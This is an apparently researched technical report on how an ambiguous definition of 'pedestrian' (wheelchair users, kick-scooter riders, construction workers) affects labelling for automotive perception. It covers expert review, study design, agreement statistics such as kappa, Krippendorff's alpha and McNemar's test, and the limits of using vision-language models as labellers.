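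The inspection of the requirements led to two additions, which require SMIRK to recognise pedestrians of any size and any appearance. They belong in a concept specification as Czarnecki and Salay describe it, since they state which variations among pedestrians the system must handle. The size requirement mattered in the tests, where the detector was slightly less accurate for children. Within 80 metres, it still found the child in 99.4 per cent of the images.

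Another requirement covers upright people only. The team adapted it from an example in AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that machine-learning components are safe. It requires SMIRK to "identify pedestrians irrespective of their upright pose with respect to the camera". Read alone, this could mean that the system must find people whether or not they are upright. But according to the explanation below it, SMIRK is not designed for people who sit or lie on the road. The sentence went through a formal inspection and still allows both readings. If a review form had included a person lying on the road, the reviewer would have had to choose between them.

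The word "appearance" has a similar weakness. The requirement covers any appearance, but the project's tests used only eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue: six adults in casual or business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. None of them uses a wheelchair or a scooter.

The inspection shows that reviewers can find attributes that a specification has left out. It is weaker evidence on whether they would find competing readings, because they looked for problems in a document and did not classify borderline cases. The evidence also comes from a single project, with no comparison group that worked without an inspection.

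### What practitioners say about unclear definitions

The interviews by Saeeda and colleagues cover more organisations, a carmaker and five suppliers. The researchers, based mainly at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, spoke to the 20 experts in 19 interviews. Most interviews took about two hours, and the full set produced more than 50 hours of transcripts. The two papers share their participants, so a finding that appears in both counts only once.

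The paper on labelling quality divides labelling errors into 18 types, of which six concern completeness, five accuracy and seven consistency. An unclear concept can cause errors in all three groups. The researchers class the doubt about the scooter as an omitted edge case, which is a completeness error. Participants mentioned insufficient guidance more often than any other accuracy error, and ambiguous instructions more often than any other consistency error. A team that sorts its errors by this scheme will have to check several error types to find the effects of one vague definition.

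The list may also omit rare but dangerous types, because the researchers began with 64 candidates and dropped those with three mentions or fewer. Four practitioners later reviewed the list and found it useful, though some suggested merging or separating types. They did not each sort the same set of errors, so their approval doesn't show that two people would put the same error under the same type.

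The companion paper names ambiguity as one of five main challenges and reports that it came up in at least 15 of the 19 interviews. The doubt about construction workers is whether they belong to the concept. The doubt about the scooter is slightly different, because the researcher who raised it already called the person "a pedestrian on a scooter" and asked only whether the person was relevant. A panel should treat these as separate questions, because someone can belong to the concept and still be too far from the road for labellers to mark.

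The participants had long experience, but none represented a regulator, and most of the labellers' complaints came from people who work with labellers. An earlier study, *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), offers some support. It drew on seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies in 2021 and 2022. One participant described labellers who had to mark whether a vehicle was in the car's own lane and were confused about what to do during a lane change. Two researchers worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent, but the example shows that the problem isn't limited to pedestrians.

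### Where expert review can fail

Reviewers who share a background may also share an assumption, and may give the same answers because of it. A research head told Saeeda and colleagues about a class list from the United States that didn't include trams. A panel of engineers from cities without trams could have approved that list unanimously. The SMIRK reviewers all worked in the same industry, and a panel like theirs might overlook how people who can't walk use the road. A team can invite a wheelchair user, an accident investigator or a road-maintenance supervisor to judge the same cases. They don't need to know how the detector works.

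Reviewers can only judge cases that someone has thought of. A verification expert at a carmaker told Saeeda and colleagues that one can't write labelling instructions for unknown scenarios, and a participant in the study by Habibullah and colleagues expected cars to meet situations "that no one could predict". Capture-recapture doesn't solve this, because it estimates how many cases these reviewers might have listed, and some cases would never occur to any of them. To find some of these cases, the organiser can draw a few hundred images of people at random from test-drive recordings, pick out those that the definition doesn't clearly settle, and add them to the forms. Another participant in the study by Habibullah and colleagues expected to learn through real-world testing how the vehicle should behave, which is a reason to repeat the review after the first drives.

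Money can also affect the answers. A labelling company that depends on a carmaker's contract has a reason to accept the carmaker's reading, and its reviewers may do so without noticing. They need not always accept it. A perception expert at a labelling supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that clients often provide guidelines, which the company frequently revises. But it is easier to revise a guide for efficiency than to tell a client that its definition leaves out wheelchair users.

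Someone outside the contract should therefore collect the forms, and the panel should see them without names. The organiser can also check which reading gains from verdicts changed in the meeting. In a constructed example, reviewers change 12 verdicts during the discussion, 11 of them towards the carmaker's reading. The carmaker may have had the better arguments, so the organiser should read the reasons recorded beside those 11 changes. If most are little more than "agreed in the meeting", the original forms are the better evidence.

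Anonymity hides who held which reading, which a safety assessor will want to know. But Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and that legal discussions can stall a project completely. The project largely removed the links between partners and their contributions, and the researchers accept that this weakens their work. A panel can leave out names but record each reviewer's role and type of employer, such as "labeller, supplier". The assessor can then see whether the disagreement is between groups or within them, which is the information they need most.

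Experts also work under different conditions from labellers. A reviewer has five minutes and a description of a man standing on a kick scooter, while a labeller may have a few seconds and an image in which the scooter is a thin grey line. Labels can still vary even if eight reviewers agree on every case, so the team also needs to study how labellers apply the definition to real recordings.

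## Designing a labelling study that can expose an unclear definition

A project's existing labels usually contain very little disagreement. Only one person labels most objects, so there is no second label to compare. When two people do label the same object, they normally follow the same guide and tend to adopt its reading of the concept.

Quality control removes much of the disagreement that remains. For EuroCity Persons, Braun and colleagues had a separate team check the labels and exchange feedback with the labellers, over several rounds if needed, until they reached a "consolidated outcome". When labellers doubted that an object belonged to a class, they marked it as an ignore region, as they did with people too small to label. These rules suit a training set, but someone who later searches the dataset for borderline cases will find only an agreed class or an unexplained ignore region,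 and can't tell who had doubts or why.

A separate study can preserve this information. Several people label each object, working from different documents, and the team keeps every answer. The study can be small because nobody needs to train a model on its labels.

### Who labels, and from which document

The team divides the labellers into groups and gives each group one of the documents it has collected, such as the labelling guide or the traffic code. Another group gets only the word "pedestrian". If a document settles a case clearly, the people who use it should mostly agree. If the labellers within each of two groups agree, but the two groups give opposite answers, their documents conflict. The answers from the group without a document show what people assume on their own. If the labelling guide doesn't mention kick scooters, the people who use it will probably answer much as this group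 does.

Everyday assumptions can differ a lot from a specialist's definition. *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) notes that the nuScenes guide requires labellers to include the rider in the box for a bicycle, for driving safety. People without the guide would probably draw the box around the bicycle alone.

The team should assign labellers to groups at random. If the carmaker's own staff use the specification and a supplier's staff use the traffic code, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the documents or from the habits of the two workforces. Labellers also shouldn't see each other's answers, and the software shouldn't suggest a class. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled four public image datasets and compared answers given with and without a suggested class. In some datasets, the suggestion made labellers more likely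 to choose that class. The effect was weak or absent in KITTI, but a team can't know in advance whether the same will be true of its own images.

Every labeller should see every object, because missing labels can look like disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes one of three labellers who gave an emotion for only 184 of 1,677 texts. On those texts alone, this labeller's measured agreement with the other two was about five times as high. Part of the rise came from the choice of texts, since the other two also agreed with each other more often on them.

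### Which objects to show

The sample needs clear, borderline and poorly visible objects. The clear ones, such as an adult walking across the road in daylight, show whether labellers have understood the task. The borderline ones come from the document comparison and the expert review, and should be close and well lit so that poor visibility can't explain disagreement about them. The poorly visible ones should be objects that everyone would classify the same way up close, which the team can check in a later frame that the labellers don't see.

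Several images of each borderline case are better than one, because a single image may have a quirk that affects the answers. For example, a team could choose 300 objects: 100 clear ones, ten images of each of 15 borderline cases, and 50 poorly visible ones.

This sample deliberately contains a far higher proportion of borderline cases than the road does, so its overall rate of disagreement is a poor estimate of the rate on the road. Suppose half the sample is borderline, and labellers disagree about 40 per cent of the borderline cases and 4 per cent of the others. They then disagree about 22 per cent of the sample. If only 1 per cent of the people in the test-drive recordings are borderline cases, the figure for the recordings is about 4.4 per cent. The team should report the rates for borderline and other cases separately, and use the recordings to estimate how common each kind is.

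About 30 of the objects should appear twice, far enough apart that labellers don't remember them. A labeller who answers differently the second time was not applying one fixed reading. The repeated objects therefore help later to distinguish different readings of the concept from slips.

### What labellers can answer

Labellers, like the expert reviewers, need an alternative to guessing. Penquitt and colleagues offered a "can't solve" option for ambiguous or unrecognisable objects, which is enough for correcting a dataset. A team examining a definition should split this option into "I can't see enough" and "the document doesn't settle this". Otherwise, a labeller who can't make out a dark shape and one who can't tell whether the definition covers a kick scooter would give the same answer.

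Labellers differ in how often they use options for marking doubt. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* examined a large set of emotion labels in which only 3,411 of 211,225 rows (1.6 per cent) were marked as very unclear examples. Some labellers with at least 100 answers never used that mark. A practice round with examples of both kinds of doubt should make the option more familiar, and the team should check how often each person chose it before comparing the groups.

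The study should also record labellers' reasons, as the review forms do. After choosing a class, the labeller marks the words in the definition that decided the choice or briefly describes what they saw. Requiring a reason for every object would be slow, and requiring one only for borderline objects would show labellers which objects are borderline, so the software can prompt for a reason on a random third of all objects.

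### How many labellers are enough

With few labellers, the share who answer "yes" depends heavily on who happens to take part. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty. If a share p of n labellers answers yes, the 95 per cent interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range for the share of yes-answers among a very large number of similar labellers. The method used to calculate it produces a range that contains the true share about 95 times in 100.

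Suppose 6 of 11 labellers call the man on the kick scooter a pedestrian. The interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.79, so the wider group might mostly reject the label or mostly accept it. With four times as many labellers and the same share saying yes (24 of 44), the interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.68, which is a little more than half as wide. To estimate an evenly split case to within ten percentage points either way, the team would need 93 labellers. Unanimity among a few people is also weak evidence. If all 11 say yes, the interval still extends down to 0.74, so a quarter of similar labellers might disagree.

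Fewer labellers are enough to detect a strong conflict between documents. If 9 of 11 labellers given one document say yes and 2 of 11 given another do, the intervals for the proportion saying yes are 0.52 to 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.48, which don't overlap. If the counts are 8 and 3, the intervals overlap, and the team would need larger groups to be confident that the documents lead to different answers.

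More images can't make up for too few people. If 11 labellers each judge ten images of kick scooters, the study has 110 answers, but someone who thinks riders include anyone on wheels will apply this reading to all ten. Statisticians estimate how many independent answers such a set is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between them. In a constructed case with ρ = 0.8, each person's ten answers are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2. The 110 answers are therefore worth about 13. Work on text ratings has found that this matters in practice. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), taking account of how raters behave across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

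Other research gives lower numbers, partly because its aims differ. In simulations for *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a measure of agreement for image labels improved little beyond six to eight labellers. That number may be enough for a team that wants one good label per object. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examines whether groups of labellers account for polarised answers, which is closer to the purpose here, and finds that about 20 people per item are enough. The team could start with 11 people in each group and add more for cases whose intervals are too wide to support a decision.

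### One broad question or two narrow ones

The wording of the question affects the answers too. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, tested this on the pedestrians in KITTI. Their method, REC√D (pronounced "rechecked"), finds likely label errors and has several people check each one with short questions. To evaluate it, the researchers needed reliable reference labels, so they had labellers draw a box around every human they could find and then asked three questions about each box:

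- Is the object a pedestrian?
- Is the object a real human?
- What is the activity? The choices were walking, running or standing; riding or driving a vehicle; sitting or lying down; and other.

Eleven people answered each question, and all three questions had a "can't see/can't solve" option, so the researchers could compare the broad question with the two narrow ones. They combined the narrow answers into a soft label, which records the share of labellers who chose each answer, by multiplying the share who saw a real human by the share who saw someone walking, running or standing. Where people disagreed strongly about the narrow questions, the researchers collected 11 more answers to each.

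| Questions | Answers per box | Average width of the 95% interval | Labelling time per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it a pedestrian?" | 11 | 0.41 | 37.87 seconds |
| Human, and activity | 22 | 0.29 | 57.03 seconds |
| Human, and activity, with extra answers for disputed boxes | 33.3 on average | 0.26 | 77.85 seconds |

The times are totals for everyone who answered. Each answer took about 3.4 seconds with the broad question and 2.6 seconds with the narrow ones, but the narrow questions needed twice as many answers.

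Penquitt and colleagues describe the narrow questions as more focused and less ambiguous. The interval widths can't confirm this, because the number of answers changed along with the wording. By the Wilson formula, asking 22 people the broad question instead of 11 would by itself reduce the average width from 0.41 to between 0.24 and 0.31, a range that includes the 0.29 observed for the narrow questions. A fair test would also have asked 22 people the broad question.

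The broad question also introduced several hundred errors into the labels, while the strategies with more answers introduced far fewer. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that cheap relabelling can add more errors than it removes. But the reference labels that defined an error came from the narrow questions, which gave those questions an advantage. These labels also excluded anyone sitting from the definition of a pedestrian. A labeller who saw the image clearly but considered a wheelchair user a pedestrian would therefore have made an "error". Nobody recorded the labellers' reasons, so we can't tell how many of the errors were of this kind.

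The narrow questions don't settle every borderline case either. A man on a moving kick scooter is both standing and riding, but the labeller could choose only one activity.

The broad question is useful for studying the definition because it lets labellers apply their own reading. The team can ask it about all the objects before asking any of the narrow questions, so that the wording of the narrow questions doesn't suggest criteria. If all 11 labellers see a human standing on a scooter but disagree about whether he is a pedestrian, they interpret the word differently.

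Multiplying the two shares can also mislead, because it assumes that doubts about one question are unrelated to doubts about the other. Suppose 9 of 11 people see a real human in a dim image, and 9 of 11 see someone standing. The product is 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67. But poor light probably causes both doubts. If the same two people have both doubts, 9 of 11 see a standing human, and the correct share is 0.82. The study should therefore ask the same people both questions and count how many answer yes to both.

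Three of the six authors worked for Quality Match, a German company that specialises in the quality of labelled data. Such a company benefits from evidence that existing labels are poor and that careful relabelling improves them. The results may still be right, and the researchers have published their code for others to check. But a team should repeat the comparison on its own images before paying for twice as many answers.

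The study's labellers worked in Ukraine for €4.50 an hour, a rate that can be used to estimate a budget. In the constructed plan, five groups of 11 people judge 300 objects and 30 repeats, which makes 18,150 judgements. If each takes 20 seconds, including the narrow questions and an occasional reason, the labelling takes about 101 hours and costs about €450 at that rate. Each person labels for just under two hours, plus the time needed to read the document. Reading a 140-page guide, like the one described to Saeeda and colleagues, would take longer than the labelling.

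### How the cut-off changes the number of pedestrians

Penquitt and colleagues used the soft labels to count the pedestrians that KITTI's original labellers had overlooked. They looked at 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian labels, and left out people who appeared very small or were mostly inside areas that KITTI marks as "don't care". If a box needed a probability of at least 0.5 to count as a pedestrian, the original labellers had missed 228 people. With a cut-off of 0.8, the number fell to 97.

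Both counts used the same images and answers. The other 131 boxes contain objects that more than half of the labellers, but not a large majority, took for pedestrians. Depending on the cut-off, the pedestrians that KITTI's labellers missed equal 25 or 11 per cent of the number they labelled. With other limits on size and location, the number missed ranges from 42 to 683. The 2026 follow-up, which covers seven KITTI classes, found an even larger effect. The number of missing objects fell from 22,710 to 961 when the researchers raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 and excluded objects less than 40 pixels tall.

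A team should therefore choose its cut-off before seeing the results and report the counts for at least one other value. It should also keep the individual answers so that others can apply a different cut-off later. Three experts rated a sample of 200 boxes, and their ratings offer some support for the probabilities. The boxes they called "maybe" a pedestrian had an average probability of 0.48.

The doubtful boxes are weaker evidence of an unclear definition than their number suggests. When the researchers looked at cases of strong disagreement, they found visual ambiguity caused by distance, poor light and people hiding one another in crowds. They also found one gap in the instructions. Some labellers had drawn boxes around the whole body, estimating the hidden parts, while others had enclosed only what they could see. Penquitt and colleagues regard both as valid and recommend that a guide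 specify which to use. A review of the concept specification should check for the same gap.

### Whether AI models can take the place of labellers

Vision-language models, which accept images and text and answer in words, already label driving data. *Application of Vision-Language Model to Pedestrians Behavior and Scene Understanding* (2025) used one, GPT-4V, to describe types of pedestrian and their behaviour. For *Poutine* (2025), a model labelled the important objects in two driving datasets, and no human checked the labels. In preliminary tests, its labels were much better when the researchers asked it yes-or-no questions instead of open ones.

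Following a labelling guide is harder. Ma and colleagues tested whether AI models can label from the real guides for the driving datasets nuScenes and PandaSet. On the nuScenes task, their best method scored 25.4 out of 100. The score also depends on placing a box accurately in three dimensions, so it doesn't measure only how well the models applied the definitions. Newer models may do better.

Ten models would cost a team much less than ten people, but even if the models were good enough, they would not be ten independent readers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for n_eff, nine such models count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent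 voters. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli found values between 4.0 and 5.8 for people on the same measure, so they were not fully independent either.

The result is similar for images. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) asked 17 vision-language models from eight families questions about images and estimated that they were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters. The correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families, so using different families helps only a little. Rewording the question for the same model helps even less, according to *SynthAVE* (2026), in which 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 votes.

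Better models may share more of their remaining mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judgements of written answers by three models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model was right in 91 to 93 per cent of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

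These studies all measure errors against an accepted answer, and a borderline case has none, so they don't show directly whether models would share a reading of "pedestrian". The models probably would, because they learned the word from similar text and images. If ten models all include the man on the scooter, a team should count that as one or two opinions.

Models may also report doubt less often than people do. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three researchers checked 127 questions on which a vision-language model had apparently made a mistake. By majority vote, they judged 15.7 per cent to be ambiguous or badly labelled, compared with 2.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The sample contained extra questions that one of the models had already flagged, so the figures don't show how common such questions are. They do suggest that a model can answer confidently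 in a case that people would question.

Combining models with people can save work but lose information that the study needs. *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (2025) proposes sending people only the images on which several models disagree. If the models all label an image according to a reading that a regulator would reject, no person sees that image. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people labelling difficult images accepted or made use of a model's suggestion about half the time. Such suggestions may improve a dataset, but an answer given after seeing one is no longer a separate reading of the concept.

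A model is more useful for preparing the study. The team can give it a few hundred images with each stakeholder's document in turn, and ask it to assign each image a class and quote the words in the document that decide it. Images are good candidates for the borderline part of the sample if their class changes between documents or the model can't cite a relevant clause. People then label the images without seeing the model's answers, and the team leaves those answers out of every count and interval.

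## Calculating labelling disagreement

A labelling study produces a table of answers, with one row for each object and one column for each labeller. An agreement coefficient reduces the table to a single number, which makes studies easier to compare but hides what the labellers disagreed about. In a constructed example that shows both effects, a developer and a regulator, each with their own reading of the concept, judge whether 200 images show a pedestrian.

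| | Regulator: yes | Regulator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: yes | 120 | 2 | 122 |
| Developer: no | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of images that get the same answer from both, here (120 + 60) / 200 = 0.90. It can be high by chance. For example, if two people never looked at the images and each said "yes" at random 95 per cent of the time, they would still agree on about 90 per cent of the images (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). Chance-corrected agreement is meant to distinguish this from agreement based on the images.

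### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced the best-known correction in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). His coefficient, kappa, applies to two people who sort the same items into categories:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each person kept their own proportion of yes answers but gave them at random. The developer says yes to 122 of the 200 images (0.61) and the regulator to 138 (0.69). By chance, they would both say yes to 0.61 × 0.69 of the images and both say no to 0.39 × 0.31, so p_e = 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.78.

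A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance. The developer and the regulator reached 78 per cent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in this form compares only two people, and the study described earlier has 11 in each group. Statisticians have proposed many extensions, which Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) review in *Beyond kappa*. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (2007), Hayes and Krippendorff complain that the number of competing coefficients leaves researchers confused, and they propose Krippendorff's alpha as the standard. Alpha works with any number of labellers and categories, and it tolerates missing answers. Its general form is

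α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement to expect by chance. For two people who answer yes or no, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a simpler version:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × o₀₁ / (n₀ × n₁)

In this formula, n is the total number of answers (two per image), n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of no and yes answers, and o₀₁ is the number of images on which the two people differ. The 200 images have 400 answers, 260 yes and 140 no, and the two people differ on 20 images. Alpha is therefore 1 − 399 × 20 / (140 × 260) = 0.78, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

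In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on six of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095 because it corrects for chance agreement. Of their 20 answers, 14 are in the same category, so they would agree on about 56 per cent of the items by chance.

With more than two labellers, alpha compares every pair of answers to the same object. It therefore suits a study with several groups, provided the team calculates it within each group as well as for everyone together. In a constructed example, two groups of 11 people judge ten clear pedestrians, ten objects that are clearly something else, and ten wheelchair users. Only one group's document counts wheelchair users as pedestrians, and everyone follows their document correctly. Alpha is 1 within each group, but 0.65 for all 22 people together. Someone who saw only the combined figure might wrongly blame careless labelling.

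### Why the two coefficients can differ

Of the 200 images in the main example, 176 show clear cases, and the developer and the regulator agree on all of them. The other 24 show borderline cases such as wheelchair users and people on kick scooters. Both say yes to two of these and no to another two. The developer alone says yes to two, and the regulator alone says yes to 18.

| Measure | All 200 images | The 24 borderline images |
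|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | −0.15 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.78 | −0.63 |

The right-hand column covers the same disagreements as the middle column but leaves out the clear images. Kappa and alpha also differ more there. Kappa suggests that the two people agree slightly less than expected by chance, whereas alpha suggests close to systematic disagreement.

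This is because the coefficients define chance differently. Kappa uses each person's own rate of saying yes. The developer says yes to 4 of the 24 images and the regulator to 20. If they answered at random at these rates, they would disagree on about 72 per cent of the images. They actually disagree on 83 per cent, which is not much more.

Alpha pools the answers before calculating the expected disagreement. The 24 images have 48 answers, half of them yes, so the expected disagreement is about 51 per cent, well below the observed 83 per cent. Alpha therefore counts the difference between the two yes-rates as disagreement, while kappa includes it in the disagreement expected by chance.

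Kappa's expected disagreement exceeds alpha's by (p₁ − p₂)² / 2, where p₁ and p₂ are the two yes-rates, apart from a small correction for the number of images. This excess is 0.003 in the full set, where the rates are 0.61 and 0.69, and 0.22 in the borderline set, where they are 0.17 and 0.83.

Suppose the developer says no to all 24 borderline images and the regulator says yes to all of them. They disagree on every image, but kappa is 0, the value for agreement at chance level, while alpha is −0.96. When two stakeholders read a definition differently, one reading is often broader, so one stakeholder says yes more often. Alpha is therefore the better choice for assessing conceptual uncertainty, though neither coefficient shows who has the broader reading.

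### Testing whether the disagreement has a direction

The team can find that out by looking only at the images on which the two people differ. In the example, there are 20 such images, and the regulator says yes to 18 of them. If the disagreements were slips equally likely in either direction, a split of about 10 to 10 would be typical.

McNemar's exact test calculates how surprising the actual split is. It treats each disagreement as the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2, in either direction, is

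p = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0004

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get no heads, one head or two heads in 20 tosses. A result this uneven would occur by chance about four times in 10,000, so the regulator's reading is very probably broader than the developer's. The calculation leaves out the 180 images on which they agree, so the team can't change the result by adding easy images.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of Bland's textbook on medical statistics, gives a real example with nearly the same kappa. In it, 94 schoolchildren in Derbyshire were asked twice whether they had ever smoked a cigarette, once in a questionnaire and once in an interview. Eighty-six gave the same answer both times, six said yes only in the interview, and two said yes only in the questionnaire. Kappa is 0.80, but McNemar's test gives p = 0.29, so the 6 to 2 split could easily be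 due to chance. Only the direction of the disagreements distinguishes this table from the previous one, which has a kappa of 0.78.

The test assumes that disagreements are independent, but disagreements over several images of the same borderline case are not. Suppose that 20 disputed images show only five different cases, with four images each, and that the developer says no to all of them and the regulator says yes. If the team counts images, p is about 0.000002. If it counts cases, there are five disagreements in the same direction and p = 2 / 2⁵, or about 0.06, which is the more appropriate figure. The comparison also involves only one developer and one regulator, so the team needs more people from each side before it can attribute the difference to their organisations or documents.

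### A score for each object

Coefficients describe a whole set of objects. To decide which images to examine, a team needs a score for each object. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, use one that takes account of labellers who can't decide. Each labeller answers "yes", "no" or "?". The paper's symbol for the score is α, which invites confusion with Krippendorff's coefficient, so the formula here has A for the ambiguity score:

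A = 1 − γ × 2 × | n_yes / (n − n_?) − 1/2 |, with γ = 1 − n_? / n

The fraction is the share of definite answers that are "yes". Twice its distance from one half is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous answer. The factor γ is the share of labellers who gave a definite answer, so each "?" raises the score. If everyone answers "?", the score is 1 by definition.

Suppose 11 labellers judge an object, and 5 say yes, 4 say no and 2 are unsure. The share of yes among the definite answers is 5/9, or 0.56, and twice its distance from one half is 0.11. γ is 9/11, or 0.82, so the score is 1 − 0.82 × 0.11 = 0.91. For another object, 9 say yes, 1 says no and 1 is unsure. The share is 0.9, twice its distance from one half is 0.8, γ is 10/11, and the score is 0.27.

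A little algebra turns the formula into something simpler:

A = 1 − | n_yes − n_no | / n

The score depends only on the margin between the numbers of yes and no answers, as a share of all answers. It is quick to calculate by hand, but very different sets of answers can have the same score.

| Yes | No | Unsure | Ambiguity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.91 |

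When six people say yes and five say no, everybody felt able to decide, but they may have read the definition differently. When ten of 11 people are unsure, the object may just be too dark to recognise. A team can use the score to sort its images, but it should keep the numbers of yes, no and unsure answers next to each score.

Schwirten and colleagues based the score on the narrow question of whether the object is a human being. A clearly visible man on a kick scooter would probably score 0 on that question. To assess the concept, the team has to calculate the score from answers to the broad question, "Is this a pedestrian?"

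The researchers also did not collect new answers for their experiments. In these, they left the most ambiguous objects out of the training and test data. They applied the score to EuroCity Persons, which has no published record of individual answers, so they had a model estimate how labellers would have answered. This is much cheaper than asking people, but a model can only reproduce patterns of disagreement like those it has learned, so it is a poor way to discover a reading that nobody has recorded yet.

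### When labellers draw boxes

All the calculations so far assume that everyone judges the same list of objects. In ordinary detection work, labellers draw their own boxes, and one may find six people in an image where another finds five. In *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations With Krippendorff's Alpha*, Nassar, Pavon-Harr and colleagues (2019) had professional labellers and paid online workers draw boxes around people, vehicles and bicycles. They then calculated alpha as if each pixel were a separate item, which avoided having to decide which boxes mark the same object.

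Measuring disagreement pixel by pixel gives large objects more influence. A nearby pedestrian whose box measures 80 by 200 pixels counts 16 times as much as a distant one whose box measures 20 by 50. Pixels also don't show where one person ends and the next begins, so a single box around two people can look much like two separate boxes.

*KαLOS finds Consensus* keeps alpha but applies it to whole objects. The method, KαLOS, has three steps.

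To match boxes, the software measures how much each labeller's boxes overlap with every other labeller's in each image. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The software discards pairs whose overlap is below a minimum and groups the rest into objects. Where several boxes almost coincide, it gives priority to matches between boxes of the same class.

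The software then builds a table with a row for each labeller and a column for each object. If a labeller worked on the image but drew no box for an object that another labeller found, the entry is "no object", which counts as an answer. If the labeller never received the image, the entry stays blank and doesn't count.

**Compute alpha.** With several categories, the formula is

α = [ (n − 1) Σ o_cc − Σ n_c (n_c − 1) ] / [ n (n − 1) − Σ n_c (n_c − 1) ]

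where n is the number of answers, n_c is the number of answers in category c, and o_cc counts the matching pairs in that category. With two labellers, each object on which they agree adds two to o_cc, because the calculation compares the first labeller with the second and the second with the first.

In this constructed example, two labellers have worked on an image with four people:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
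|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | pedestrian | pedestrian | rider | no object |
| Labeller B | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |

The labellers gave eight answers: six "pedestrian", one "rider" and one "no object". They agree on two of the four people, which makes four matching pairs when each pair is counted in both orders. Alpha is (7 × 4 − 6 × 5) / (8 × 7 − 6 × 5) = −2/26, or −0.08. Because "pedestrian" makes up six of the eight answers, chance would produce agreement on 54 per cent of the people. Alpha is negative because the labellers agree on only 50 per cent.

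### What to check before trusting the result

A single image is a weak basis for calculating alpha, especially if nearly everyone in it is a pedestrian. Suppose two labellers find the same 50 people and agree that 49 are pedestrians, but one labeller calls the last person a rider and the other calls them a pedestrian. Raw agreement is 0.98, but alpha is 0. Alpha would also be 0 with five people or 500, because a category that is used only once can never produce a match. If both labellers called everyone a pedestrian, the formula would divide zero by zero, and the software would need a special rule for the image.

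By default, KαLOS calculates alpha for each image and averages the results. It treats combining all the images into one table only as a secondary measure, because an image with 100 objects would then outweigh many images with one object each. For street scenes in which "pedestrian" dominates, a team should calculate both and check whether a low average comes from many disagreements or from single disagreements in otherwise uniform images.

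The entry "no object" is also ambiguous. Labeller A may have overlooked the fourth person, or she may have seen a wheelchair user and concluded that none of the classes covered him. Only the second explanation concerns the concept, but the table has the same entry for both. The team can ask her, or provide a class called "person, but not in any listed class".

Labellers who follow different rules for drawing boxes can also appear to have missed objects. Suppose one labeller follows the nuScenes rule for cyclists and draws a box equivalent to 1.8 by 1.9 metres around a bicycle and its rider, seen from the side. Another draws a box of 0.6 by 1.8 metres around the person alone. The smaller box lies inside the larger one, so their overlap is 1.08 / 3.42, or 0.32. If the minimum overlap for a match is 0.5, the software counts two objects and records each labeller as having missed one.

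The choice of minimum overlap is therefore important. KαLOS derives it from the data by comparing the overlap between boxes that different labellers drew on the same image with the overlap between boxes from different images, which can only be coincidence. The minimum is the overlap at which a real match and a coincidence are equally likely. For LVIS, a large collection of everyday images, it was about 0.35 overall, about 0.02 for small objects and 0.51 for large ones. Distant pedestrians are small objects, so with a minimum that suits nearby people, two labellers' boxes around the same distant person may count as two people.

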